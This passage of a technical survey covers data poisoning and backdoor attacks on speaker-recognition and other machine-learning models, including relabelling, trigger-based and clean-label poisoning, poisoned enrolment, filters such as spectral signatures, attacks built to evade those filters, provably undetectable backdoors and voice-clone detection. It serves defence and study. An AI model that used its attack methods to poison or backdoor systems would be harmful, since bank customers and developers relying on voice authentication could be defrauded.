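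The example also assumes that the network hasn't trained on the false labels. If it has, training has already pulled the two voices together.

Some methods from earlier sections help a little. Leaving a clip's whole video out of the centroid works if all the false clips come from one video, but an attacker can spread them over many. Sorting the clips into groups by voice, as Mendonça and colleagues did for shared accounts, can show that two people are speaking under O'Brien's name. The developer still needs a trusted recording to tell which of them is O'Brien, because taking the larger group gives the wrong answer once most of the clips are the impostor's.

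### Relabelling one category

An attacker who can edit labels doesn't have to supply any recordings. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) tested this on a network that identifies vehicles by sound. The dataset has about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, 84.4% of them cars and 2.7% trucks. Dahme changed the label on 48 truck recordings to "car", which was 0.5% of all labels in the dataset but about 26% of the trucks in the training data. Averaged over three training runs, the network then classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

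Overall accuracy hides the attack because trucks are rare. If an attack affects only one category, and that category makes up a share β of the test, then

$$\Delta\text{Acc}\le\beta$$

Even if the network gets every truck wrong, its accuracy can't fall by more than about 2.7 percentage points. A program that always answered "car" would be right about 84% of the time. Such an attack is even harder to notice in speaker datasets. In a test with 5,994 equally common speakers, getting one of them wrong every time lowers accuracy by 0.017 percentage points. Dahme recommends checking accuracy separately for each category, which would have exposed the errors on trucks. For speakers, this check would also need correctly labelled test recordings, and an attacker who can edit the training labels may be able to edit the test labels.

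The experiment's results need some caution. Overall accuracy should have fallen by up to 2.7 points but didn't fall, so either the original network already misidentified many trucks or the new one happened to do better on other vehicles. The test also seems to have contained only about 39 trucks. Dahme reports relabelling 192 trucks for the highest dose, but the training data had only about 182. The limit on lost accuracy still holds, because it follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on the exact success rate.

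Dahme also tried to turn the attack into a backdoor by adding a mark to the altered recordings. The network misidentified 94.87% of trucks both with and without the mark, because so many truck labels were false that the mark made no difference.

Wrong labels spread over a large category can have much less effect. *Pop Goes the Verifier* (2026) tests a system that checks whether a voice comes from a live person. Flipping the labels of 20% of the fake recordings lowered the system's accuracy from 37.52% to 37.21%. This is weak evidence, since the system was already wrong more often than right, but it fits the idea that where false labels are placed matters more than how many there are.

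### Backdoors with false labels

A backdoor undermines the assumption that a network learns correct labels first. Unlike honest errors, deliberate ones can be consistent, because an attacker can give every poisoned clip the same trigger and the same false label. The network can then learn a simple rule connecting the two. Once it has, its predictions for the poisoned clips agree with their false labels, so methods such as OR-Gate and CEC, which look for disagreement, would probably accept the clips.

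Fortier and colleagues planted backdoors in VoxCeleb2, using brief everyday noises as triggers. To attack one target, they added the noise to 20% of the recordings from 250 speakers and relabelled those recordings as the target's. This changed 1,062 of 124,459 training recordings. The table shows how often the trigger made the network name the target, and how often the network identified the speaker correctly in clean recordings. A network trained without poisoned data was correct 92.17% of the time.

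| Number of targets | Training data poisoned | Average attack success | Accuracy on clean recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85% | 97.5% | 92.14% |
| 5 | 4.04% | 83.7% | 92.08% |
| 10 | 8.15% | 72.3% | 91.96% |
| 20 | 16.63% | 75.4% | 91.56% |
| 50 | 16.63% | 66.0% | 91.05% |

With 50 targets, each with its own noise, success ranged from 50% to 93%. Fortier and colleagues suspect that the network learned the most distinctive noises but not some of the others. When they used one noise for 20 targets, it produced the intended name only 5% of the time and one of the other 19 names 95% of the time. The network had learned that the noise meant one of those 20 names, which was all it could learn from the labels.

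These figures are for identification. A bank uses verification, and its customers usually aren't in the training data, so an attacker can't label poisoned recordings with a customer's name. Fortier and colleagues instead targeted training speakers who sounded like the customer. When the two voices had a similarity of 0.33 to 0.73, the attack mostly succeeded less than 20% of the time. Its success rate exceeded 90% for several pairs with a similarity above 0.80, but it didn't work well on some equally similar pairs, and pairs this similar are rare.

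An older attack, in *Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* (2020), doesn't require the attacker to know anything about the customer. The attacker groups the training speakers by voice, gives each group a different trigger, and then tries the triggers one after another. Fortier and colleagues couldn't get this to work on VoxCeleb2. It can also take up to 25 attempts, and a bank would probably block the caller long before that.

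In *GDBACK*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a trigger that is harder to notice. They slightly delayed some frequencies in the speech relative to others, which hardly changes how it sounds or looks in the usual visual displays. They altered 5% of the clips in two datasets of 251 speakers each and labelled all the altered clips as the same person. The attack succeeded between 94.7% and 99.7% of the time across three kinds of network. Accuracy on clean clips stayed within 1.6 percentage points of that of a network trained only on clean clips.

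They then tested several defences, none of which removed the backdoor at an acceptable cost:

| Defence | Effect on clean speech | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Removing high frequencies | Accuracy of one network fell from 98.9% to 13.6% | Still worked 98.9% of the time |
| Randomly disturbing the timing of frequencies | Almost none | Almost none |
| Further training on clean clips | None or a slight improvement | Little |
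| Removing the network's least active neurons | Harmful when strong enough to affect the backdoor | Weakened it |

They also ran Neural Cleanse, a program that searches a trained network for signs of a trigger. It gave the target a suspicion score of 1.71, below its alarm level of 2, and several innocent speakers scored as high or higher. Reversing the exact delays did disable the backdoor, but a defender would have to know what those delays were. (A trigger can also be a particular person's voice, which a later section covers.)

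### Whether an independent voice check would catch them

The attacks by Fortier and colleagues and by Xiong and colleagues both label people's voices with someone else's name. Comparing each recording with a trusted one of the named person should therefore catch most of the poisoned recordings, however well the attacker hides the trigger. This would stop the attack before training, which matters because Xiong and colleagues' results show that it is hard to remove afterwards.

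This is only an inference, though. Kamel and colleagues write that consistency checks often detect dirty-label poison, and Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) write in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* that people can easily spot relabelled clips. Neither paper measures this. Fortier and colleagues tested no defences, and the defences in *GDBACK* don't compare voices with names. There may be no published test of an independent voice check against this kind of poison.

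The check would probably have detected these attacks easily. VoxCeleb2 speakers had an average of about 21 recordings in Fortier and colleagues' training data. The attack on a single speaker added 1,062 false ones, so if that speaker was typical, 98% of the recordings under that name belonged to other people. The attack on 50 speakers added an average of about 414 false recordings per target. Xiong and colleagues' target had about 12 false clips for every genuine one. A developer could have noticed any of these attacks by counting the recordings under each name, without comparing any voices, though a more careful attacker would plant fewer.

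Even a good voice check, like the one in the earlier example that misses 5% of wrong labels, would leave about 53 of the 1,062 false recordings in place. Nobody has tested whether 53 would be enough for the attack to work. Xiong and colleagues found that their attack weakened in several tests when they poisoned less than 5% of the data, but Kamel and colleagues describe one using converted voices that needed only 1%. The developer can avoid the question by setting aside every recording under a name once the check has flagged hundreds of them.

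As explained earlier, the check could miss almost all of an attack if the checking network had learned the same trigger or the attacker used a good clone. The attacker could also choose source speakers who sound like the target, which is easier if the threshold is low.

### Poison with true labels

Clean-label poison passes the voice check because the voice belongs to the person named in the label. An attacker plants a backdoor this way by adding the trigger to genuine recordings of the target and leaving the labels unchanged.

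Poisoning data with true labels is harder than with false ones, because the network can already recognise the target by voice and is less likely to learn the trigger. Xin and colleagues compared the two methods on a network that recognises ten spoken words. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time when they poisoned 2% of the data with false labels. Reaching that rate with true labels took 5% of the data, or about 1,000 clips, and a second kind of network needed more.

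An attacker can reduce this number by choosing which recordings to alter. Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems*, attacked systems that work out what a speaker is asking for. Their attack succeeded 99.8% of the time when they poisoned 10% of the training data, and 99.3% of the time when they poisoned only 1.5% but chose recordings that were hard for a similar model to classify. The network presumably relies more on the trigger when the speech is hard to classify. Two existing defences had mixed success against the attack.

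Neither experiment involved identity labels, and the percentages don't carry over easily. A clean-label attacker can only alter recordings of the target, and an average speaker's 182 clips make up just 0.017% of VoxCeleb2, far short of 1.5%. The attacker would have to add thousands of genuine recordings of the target, which would stand out in a count, or succeed with a much smaller share of the data. Xiong and colleagues leave clean-label versions of their attack to future research. The risk is greater in a system with few speakers, because each person supplies a larger share of the recordings.

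Another clean-label method, called feature collision, needs no trigger. Kamel and colleagues write it as

$$x_p=\arg\min_x\ \|g(x)-g(x_t)\|^2+\lambda\|x-x_b\|^2$$

Here x_b is a genuine recording with a true label, x_t is a recording of the person the attacker wants the network to misidentify, and g(x) is the list of features the network computes from a recording. The first term makes the features of the altered recording x_p similar to those of x_t, and the second keeps x_p close to x_b, so that it sounds the same to a listener. λ sets the balance between the two terms. A network that trains on x_p under its true label may then give that label to x_t as well.

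For images, this attack needed only one altered example when the developer retrained part of an existing network, but as many as 50 when the developer trained the whole network. Researchers have studied it less in audio. A checking network that computes different features from the developer's network would probably identify the original speaker and accept the label. One that computes similar features might identify the other person and flag the clip, so two dissimilar checkers could be more useful than two similar ones.

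Some poison described as clean-label may not be. In listening tests for *VenoMave* (2020), an attack on speech recognition, people couldn't always make out the original words, and the researchers concluded that some of the samples weren't really clean-label. They recommend such a test for any attack claimed to be clean-label. *WaveFuzz* (2022) included one, in which 20 volunteers had to say which of three people was speaking in an altered clip. A voice check may detect an alteration that changes the voice enough for a listener to notice.

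### Poisoned enrolment recordings

Enrolment uses so few recordings that an attacker can easily supply half of them. Li, Baird and Lin (2022), in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, considered an attacker who has broken into a customer's home network and replaces some of the recordings the customer sends to a web service. To simulate this, they replaced five of each victim's ten recordings with the attacker's, then trained a speaker network called Deep Speaker on all the accounts. The network accepted both the victim and the attacker as the victim more than 90% of the time, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

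Li and colleagues looked for a difference between attacked and normal accounts by plotting the network's embeddings, but the two kinds were thoroughly mixed. They blame the formula that Deep Speaker uses in training:

$$L=\max\left(\|f(v)-f(a)\|^2-\|f(v)-f(n)\|^2+\alpha,\ 0\right)$$

In an attacked account, let f(v) be the embedding of a victim's recording, f(a) the embedding of an attacker's recording under the same name, and f(n) the embedding of another customer's recording. Training reduces the loss L, which brings f(v) and f(a) together until they are closer to each other than to f(n) by a margin α. Tao and colleagues pointed out this weakness in networks that check their own training labels.

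Their solution, Guardian, is a second network trained to recognise attacked accounts. To get enough examples, Li and colleagues trained several copies of Deep Speaker, each with different victims. Guardian takes two embeddings from one account, arranged in alternating rows so that it can compare them number by number. It estimates the chance that the account has been attacked, and does this for ten random pairs. The software then finds the 11 known accounts with the most similar sets of estimates and classifies the account by majority vote.

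The table compares Guardian with three other methods. Accuracy is the share of all accounts, attacked or normal, that each one classified correctly.

| Method | Accuracy, 5% of accounts attacked | Recall | Accuracy, 10% attacked | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 75.4% | 48.8% | 45.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 52.0% | 58.3% | 52.0% | 52.8% |
| Network adapted from face recognition | 63.9% | 80.4% | 52.9% | 58.8% |
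| Guardian | 95.0% | 95.3% | 93.9% | 91.0% |

Li and colleagues summarise this as 95% for Guardian and 60% for existing methods. The 60% is accuracy, and the existing methods recognised between 45% and 80% of attacked accounts. They also lacked the extra training examples and paired embeddings that account for much of Guardian's advantage. Guardian's recall fell to 26.6% without the extra examples and to 35.0% without the pairs. With one random pair instead of ten, it was 45.8%, probably because a single pair contains both voices only 56% of the time.

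False alarms would be a problem in practice. Guardian's figures imply that it wrongly flags about 5% of normal accounts. If attackers had reached 100 of a bank's 100,000 customer accounts, Guardian would find about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 5,000 others. Li and colleagues suggest suspending registration and having an expert investigate each flagged account, which would be a lot of work for so few attacks.

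Guardian was also less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Its recall fell to 80% on recordings from a second dataset, though that dataset has only 108 people. When the attacker used clones of the victims' voices instead of a real person's voice, recall fell to 12.4%, so Li and colleagues pair Guardian with a separate detector for fake voices.

Kamel and colleagues report that Mohammadi and colleagues improved on Guardian in 2024 with another combination of a neural network and nearest neighbours, tested with 5% of the data poisoned. They give no figures for the improvement. They question how realistic both studies are, because an attacker may not be able to insert recordings under a victim's name and real services usually ask for fewer than ten recordings.

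Having fewer enrolment recordings can make an attack easier. Suppose two recordings of one person have a similarity of 0.71, recordings of different people have a similarity of 0, and the bank accepts a caller who scores at least 0.4 against the average of the enrolment recordings. If one of three recordings is the attacker's, the attacker's next call scores 0.34 and is rejected, but if one of two is the attacker's, the call scores 0.50 and is accepted.

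Many systems don't retrain their network when a customer enrols, so the network doesn't learn to treat the two voices as one. The bank could then compare the enrolment recordings with each other before accepting them. If ten recordings were split evenly between two people, 25 of the 45 possible pairs would combine different voices, and those pairs should score much lower than the rest. The bank wouldn't need to identify the customer's voice, because it could ask the customer to enrol again in a branch. Li and colleagues didn't compare Guardian with this kind of check, so it isn't clear that a bank would need a specially trained detector. The check would fail if the attacker replaced every recording, because the recordings would all match, but the customer would probably notice that the system no longer recognised them.

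## Finding planted examples by the traces they leave in a trained model

A voice check can miss planted recordings if their labels are true or if the checking network has learned the same trigger. In those cases, the developer can train a model on the suspect data, examine how it represents each example, remove the suspicious examples and train a second model on the rest. Researchers developed most methods of this kind for images, but the same steps apply to text and audio.

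Each layer of a neural network turns the input into a new list of numbers. The list from one of the last layers is the network's representation of the input, such as a speaker embedding. In the earlier example of a keyboard click added to other people's recordings, the network learns to label the genuine clips as the bank customer because of the voice, and the planted clips because of the click. Its representations of the two kinds of clip often differ, even though it gives them the same label.

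### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, built a filter on this difference. After training the first network, the software takes each label in turn and does the following:

1. It collects the representation R(x) of every example with that label.
2. It subtracts the average representation from each one.
3. It finds the direction v along which the results vary most.
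4. It gives each example a score, the square of its position along that direction:

$$\tau_i=\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

5. It removes the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of planted examples the developer expects.

Suppose eight clips carry the customer's name, two of them planted, and each representation has only two numbers. The average is (5, 4).

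| Clips | Representations | After subtracting the average | Distance from average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | (4, 7) and (4, 1) | (-1, 3) and (-1, -3) | 3.16 | 1 |
| Genuine | (4, 5) and (4, 3) | (-1, 1) and (-1, -1) | 1.41 | 1 |
| Genuine | (4, 4.5) and (4, 3.5) | (-1, 0.5) and (-1, -0.5) | 1.12 | 1 |
| Planted | (8, 4.5) and (8, 3.5) | (3, 0.5) and (3, -0.5) | 3.04 | 9 |

After the subtraction, the squares of the first numbers add up to 24 and the squares of the second numbers to 21. The products of the two numbers add up to zero, so the direction of greatest variation is (1, 0), and each clip's score is the square of its first number. The planted clips score 9 and the genuine ones score 1. A filter that removed the clips furthest from the average would have removed two genuine ones first. Since the developer expects up to two planted clips, the software removes three clips,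 the two planted ones and one genuine one.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method can separate the two groups if their averages are far enough apart:

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here μ_D and μ_W are the average representations of the clean and planted examples, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The planted share, ε, must be below half. The averages have to be at least 7.7σ apart if 10% of the clips are planted, and at least 24.5σ apart if 1% are. The method may work with smaller gaps, because Tran and colleagues didn't try to find the smallest constant.

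The filter was tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten categories, with 250 or 500 planted images added to one category. It removed every planted image in 20 of 36 runs. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but the trigger's success rate still fell from 74% to 2% after retraining. The first network had also learned the trigger least well in that run, so a weak backdoor seems to leave a weaker trace. The method failed when applied to the images themselves instead of the network's representations of them.

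### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for two groups instead of one direction. They take the representations for one label, reduce each to ten numbers, and divide them into two groups with k-means, a standard grouping method. K-means produces two groups even when the data is clean, so the developer still has to work out whether one of them is planted.

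One clue is the relative size of the two groups. Clean categories split fairly evenly, 70% to 30% at most, while categories with 15% planted examples split 85% to 15%. Another clue is the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are. Clean categories scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones scored more, but one poisoned category scored only 0.09. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspicious group and then use it to classify that group. If the new network mostly gives the examples the label they already have, they are probably genuine. If it mostly gives them another label, they are probably planted, and that label shows which category they came from.

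With 10% of the data planted, the grouping sorted handwritten digits into clean and planted with nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 59% when Chen and colleagues grouped the raw images. It also worked perfectly on film reviews, where the researchers had added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. The software isolated a group of 479 reviews whose main words included the signature along with "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews.

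Later tests were less favourable. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that many sets of clean images had silhouette scores as high as sets that included backdoor examples, so relying on that score would cause many false alarms. Spectral signatures can miss planted examples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested them on categories with 800 images, 100 of them planted by an attack that leaves no visible trigger in the training data. For most pairs of categories, spectral signatures found none of the planted images.

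### Tests on code and speech

Researchers have also tried spectral signatures on models that process computer code. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) reports that spectral signatures detected simple triggers well in earlier work on small code models. The original method uses only the direction of greatest variation, but versions for code often use several directions. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that the usual settings were not the best for most of the attacks it tested, and that the best number of directions depends on how much of the data is planted, which a developer doesn't know in advance.

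There is less evidence on speech, and Kamel and colleagues point out that research on poisoning in this area has no standard benchmarks. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared several filters on a network that recognises spoken commands. They added a quiet clap to 5,407 recordings of miscellaneous words and labelled them "left".

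| Filter | Planted clips removed | Clean clips removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Random removal | 29.8% | 30.0% | 99.5% |
| Activation clustering | 4.2% | 24.4% | 99.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 70.3% | 43.3% | 99.5% |
| Clustering without labels | 99.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

Activation clustering did worse than removing clips at random. Thebaud and colleagues suggest that the clap was too quiet and the share of planted clips too high for the older methods. The high share is probably a large part of the explanation, because both older methods assume that planted examples are a minority. The dataset had only 3,577 genuine recordings of "left", so 60% of the clips with that label were planted.

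The last filter in the table is their own. It first trains a network without labels, teaching it to give matching outputs for differently altered versions of the same clip. It then sorts the clips into 1,000 groups by the network's representations of them and keeps only those with the most common label in their group. It uses the clips it kept to find the directions in the representations that best separate the labels, then sorts all the clips again. A planted clip still sounds mostly like the word in it, so it is usually grouped with recordings of similar words, where its false label is in the minority.

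When the clap was five times louder, this filter removed only 0.02% of the planted clips, probably because the loud claps formed groups of their own in which nearly every label was "left". With a dog's bark as the trigger, the filter removed 97.6% of the planted clips, but the remaining 130 or so still gave the attack a 22% success rate. In a separate test, a few dozen planted clips were enough to raise the success rate sharply.

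### Examples that the network learns too quickly

A trigger can also affect how fast a network learns. The link between a click and a name is a simpler pattern than a person's voice, so the network may learn the planted clips in the first few epochs. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a method from 2021, makes use of this. According to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), it identifies backdoor examples early in training and then reverses their effect by gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce its loss. Gradient ascent adjusts them to increase the loss on the suspicious examples:

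$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{suspect}},y_{\text{suspect}})$$

Here η sets the size of each step. The network gradually unlearns the connection between the click and the customer's name.

Filters for honest error usually treat a high loss as suspicious instead, so a developer who uses only that kind of filter will tend to keep clips with a trigger. But a low loss early in training isn't proof of poisoning. Thirty similar clips from one interview may be just as easy to learn, so the developer should listen to a sample before discarding anything. Xin and Lv (2024) write in *SpeechGuard* that Anti-Backdoor Learning may also suit speech recognition but needs more testing there. A later section covers the detector described in that paper, which checks the recordings a model receives in use.

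### Tracing a wrong answer back to its source

If a backdoor has already caused harm, the developer can start from the harmful output and look for the training recordings that caused it. Suppose a bank's system accepts a fraudulent call as coming from a customer. The developer could remove one recording, retrain the network and see whether it still accepts the call, but doing this for each of a million recordings would take too much computation.

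Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining:

$$\Delta L(z_{\text{call}})\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{call}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

z is one of n training recordings, and the left side is the estimated change in the loss for the accepted call if z is removed. The two gradients show how each recording would change the network's parameters, and H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. A large positive value means removing z would make the network less likely to accept the call. If the recordings with the highest values share the same keyboard click, the developer can use provenance records to find everything else from the same contributor.

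The calculation takes a lot of compute for large networks, because H has a row and a column for every parameter. Removing one of 1,000 planted recordings would change very little, since the network would learn the same rule from the other 999. The ranking is therefore more informative than the size of any one value. Tracing also can't begin until someone notices a bad output. Tran and colleagues say influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors for this reason, because a backdoored network makes no unusual mistakes on ordinary test inputs.

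### Poison that passes the filters

All of these methods rely on planted examples being unusual in some way, and an adaptive attacker can try to make them look ordinary. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested such attacks against five filters. Each filter discarded the most extreme 5% of each category by a different measure: distance from the category's average, distance from that average along the line between the two categories, distance from the nearest neighbours, distance outside the main directions of variation, or how badly the model fitted the example.

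Adding 3% planted data raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film-review rating program's from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five data filters was in use. The method included placing many planted examples at the same point. A filter that measures each example's distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour will flag a single odd example, but it will miss six identical copies because each has five neighbours at a distance of zero.

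These results come from simple linear models, and the attacks aimed to raise the overall error rate, not to plant a backdoor. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Even so, the attack hardly affected a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. The filters do make attacks harder, since they stopped all the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried.

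Qi, Xie and colleagues (*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, 2022) asked whether planted examples have to form a separate group in the network's representations. They designed two attacks to prevent this separation. Some examples with the trigger keep their true labels, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone. The triggers in the training data are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later. The table compares these adaptive attacks with six ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, each with 150 mislabelled images. SCAn and SPECTRE, both from 2021, are newer filters that also look for separate groups.

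| Filter | Planted images removed, ordinary attacks | Planted images removed, adaptive attacks | Success of adaptive attacks after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54% to 98% | 13% and 10% | 62% and 93% |
| Activation clustering | 0% to 100% | 0% and 0% | 76% and 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0% to 100% | 0% and 0% | 78% and 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 96% to 100% | 7% and 0% | 69% and 95% |

SPECTRE removed nearly all the poison from every ordinary attack and only 0.2% of the clean images, so a developer has good reason to use it against attackers who don't know about it. The filters also began to detect the adaptive attacks when Qi and colleagues planted 1,000 mislabelled images instead of 150. A boundary fitted with knowledge of which images were planted still showed a difference between them and the clean images, which a better filter might find.

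In speaker data, the adaptive attacks would still label one person's voice with another's name, so an independent voice check could catch the planted clips even if they didn't form a group in the trained model.

### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about a different attacker, who trains the model and hands it to a client. In two situations, this attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor, meaning that no efficient program can tell the altered model from an honestly trained one.

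In the first case, the client can submit inputs and see the model's answers but doesn't examine its code. The dishonest trainer adds a component that checks whether one part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest, and changes the answer if it is. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input, so the client can't find one by testing. This works for any classifier if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and most cryptography also assumes they exist.

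In the second, the client can examine everything, including the training data and every number in the model. This part of the proof covers only certain simple networks. One of them has the form

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

An honest trainer picks the numbers g_i at random and learns only the weights w_i from the data, but a dishonest trainer picks g_i with a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, reversing its sign and therefore the answer. Telling these g_i from truly random numbers would require solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. Unless they are wrong, no spectral method could find this backdoor.

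The proof doesn't directly cover an attacker who only supplies recordings. It covers a trainer who alters the model itself and a trainer who uses honest data but chooses the random numbers dishonestly, and a data supplier can do neither. Goldwasser and colleagues write that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable, citing spectral signatures as the reason. Qi and colleagues' results weaken that reason, but an attack that gets past four filters doesn't prove that every filter would fail.

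The proof matters more to a developer who downloads a finished speaker network to check labels with. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three possible protections:

- The trainer could provide a cryptographic proof that they followed the agreed procedure. The random numbers would have to come from the client or another trusted source, and producing the proof takes far more computing than the training does.
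- The client could train the model a little further. This may not help, because a dishonest trainer can build any network so that further training doesn't change it.
- The client could average the model's answers over several copies of each input with random noise added. This removes backdoors that need only a small change to the input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change.

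A developer who trains the network with their own software and random numbers avoids this particular attack, though not poisoned data.

### Many names with few clips each

Identity data causes a problem of its own for these methods. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per category, while VoxCeleb2 has only about 182 clips per speaker. Tran and colleagues' guarantee for real datasets, as opposed to unlimited data, requires the number of examples n under one label to grow in line with

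$$\frac{d\,\log n}{\varepsilon}$$

where d is how many numbers each representation has. With 512 numbers and 10% of the clips planted, d/ε alone is 5,120, or 28 times the average number of clips per speaker. The formula leaves out a constant and describes when success is guaranteed, so the method might still work with fewer clips.

With so few clips, chance alone produces directions of high variation. If the 512 numbers varied independently with a variance of 1, the largest variance in any direction would appear to be about

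$$\left(1+\sqrt{d/n}\right)^2$$

If genuine clips' embeddings have a variance of 1 in every direction, the largest variance expected by chance along any direction is 7.2 for 182 clips but only 1.7 for 5,000. Planted clips that make up a share ε of the total, at an average distance Δ from the genuine ones, add ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two groups. If 10% of clips are planted at a distance of 4, they raise the variance from 1 to about 2.4, which is above the chance figure for 5,000 clips but well below it for 182. Real embeddings vary more in some directions than others, so the problem is probably less severe in practice. Reducing the embeddings to ten numbers, as Chen and colleagues do, lowers the chance figure for 182 clips to 1.5, but this helps only if those ten numbers still reflect the trigger.

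Innocent differences can also look like planted groups. Conan O'Brien's clips, for example, might split into studio recordings and phone calls. Filtering can still work on a varied category. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one category, "pets", and planted images of cars in it, their filter removed every planted image in all eight runs. But that category had about 10,000 clean images, and a speaker with 182 clips from a dozen videos gives the software much less data.

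Mistakes also add up when a dataset has thousands of names. If only 5% of clean names appeared to contain two groups, activation clustering would wrongly flag about 300 of the 5,994 speakers in VoxCeleb2. If a developer used spectral signatures and assumed that up to 10% of the clips under every name were planted, the method would discard 15% of the dataset, or about 164,000 clips, even if the attacker had targeted only one person.

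If an attack adds enough false recordings under one name, the filter can remove the genuine ones first. In Fortier and colleagues' attack on a single speaker, about 98% of the recordings under the target's name were false. The average would then lie close to the false recordings, so the genuine ones would get the highest scores. The developer should therefore count the recordings under each name before running the filter.

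Methods that compare clips across the whole dataset should be less affected by small categories. Anti-Backdoor Learning can be used to find quickly learned clips under all names at once. Thebaud and colleagues' filter could group clips by voice without using the names. Fortier and colleagues relabelled only 20% of each source speaker's recordings, so the false labels would be a minority in each group. If an attacker added 182 clips of a new voice and labelled them all as O'Brien, the filter would miss them, because every clip in that group would have the same false name.

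## Detecting cloned and altered voices

An attacker can clone Conan O'Brien's voice instead of putting his name on someone else's speech. The cloned clips sound like O'Brien and carry his name, so filters that compare the voice with the name will mostly accept them. Criminals already use cloned voices to deceive people. Kamel and colleagues cite a 2019 case in which fraudsters imitated a German chief executive and persuaded a British energy executive to transfer €220,000.

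### Why a voice check accepts a clone

The two main kinds of cloning software are text-to-speech, which reads written text aloud in the chosen voice, and voice conversion, which keeps the words of an existing recording and changes the voice. According to *De-AntiFake* (2025), both use the target's speaker embedding as a guide. Newer "zero-shot" systems can use a few seconds of speech to copy the voice of someone who wasn't in their training data.

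A speaker verifier also compares embeddings, but it is trained only to tell people apart. The small flaws that synthesis leaves in the sound don't help with this, so training doesn't push the verifier to detect them.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, measured how often a speaker verifier accepts cloned voices. They trained three public cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set the verifier's threshold so that it accepted only 0.01% of human impostors.

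| Cloning system | Type | Clones accepted | Average similarity to the real voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | Text-to-speech | 82.7% | 0.68 |
| GPT-SoVITS | Text-to-speech | 56.2% | 0.60 |
| RVC | Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.56 |

Two genuine recordings of one person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, so a threshold high enough to stop most of these clones would also reject many genuine clips. Hong and colleagues conclude that commercial systems are easy to bypass, but the verifier they describe is ECAPA-TDNN, a research network trained on VoxCeleb, and a bank's system might do better or worse.

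A much larger test gave a similar result. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection of genuine and fake speech. The paper's verifier, also an ECAPA-TDNN, had an equal error rate of 5.2% against human impostors and 32.1% against the fakes.

### How a detector of synthetic speech works

A synthetic speech detector checks for those flaws and can work without identifying the speaker. Most current detectors have two parts. The first is a large speech network, such as wav2vec 2.0 or XLS-R, that has already learned general patterns from unlabelled recordings (436,000 hours of them for XLS-R). It turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers. The second part is a smaller classifier that combines these lists into one score for the whole clip. Developers train the classifier on recordings marked as genuine or generated, and often train the large network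 further at the same time.

Hong and colleagues tested several detector designs on fakes from the three cloning systems in the table, the same systems that produced the training fakes. A detector that used hand-designed sound measurements had an equal error rate of 12.43%. The rate was 1.37% for AASIST, a neural network that works directly on the sound, and 0.83% for XLS-R combined with AASIST.

Background noise at a tenth of the speech's power raised that last figure to 16.24%. Adding artificial noise to the training recordings brought it back down to 2.55%, so a developer can prepare a detector for noise fairly easily.

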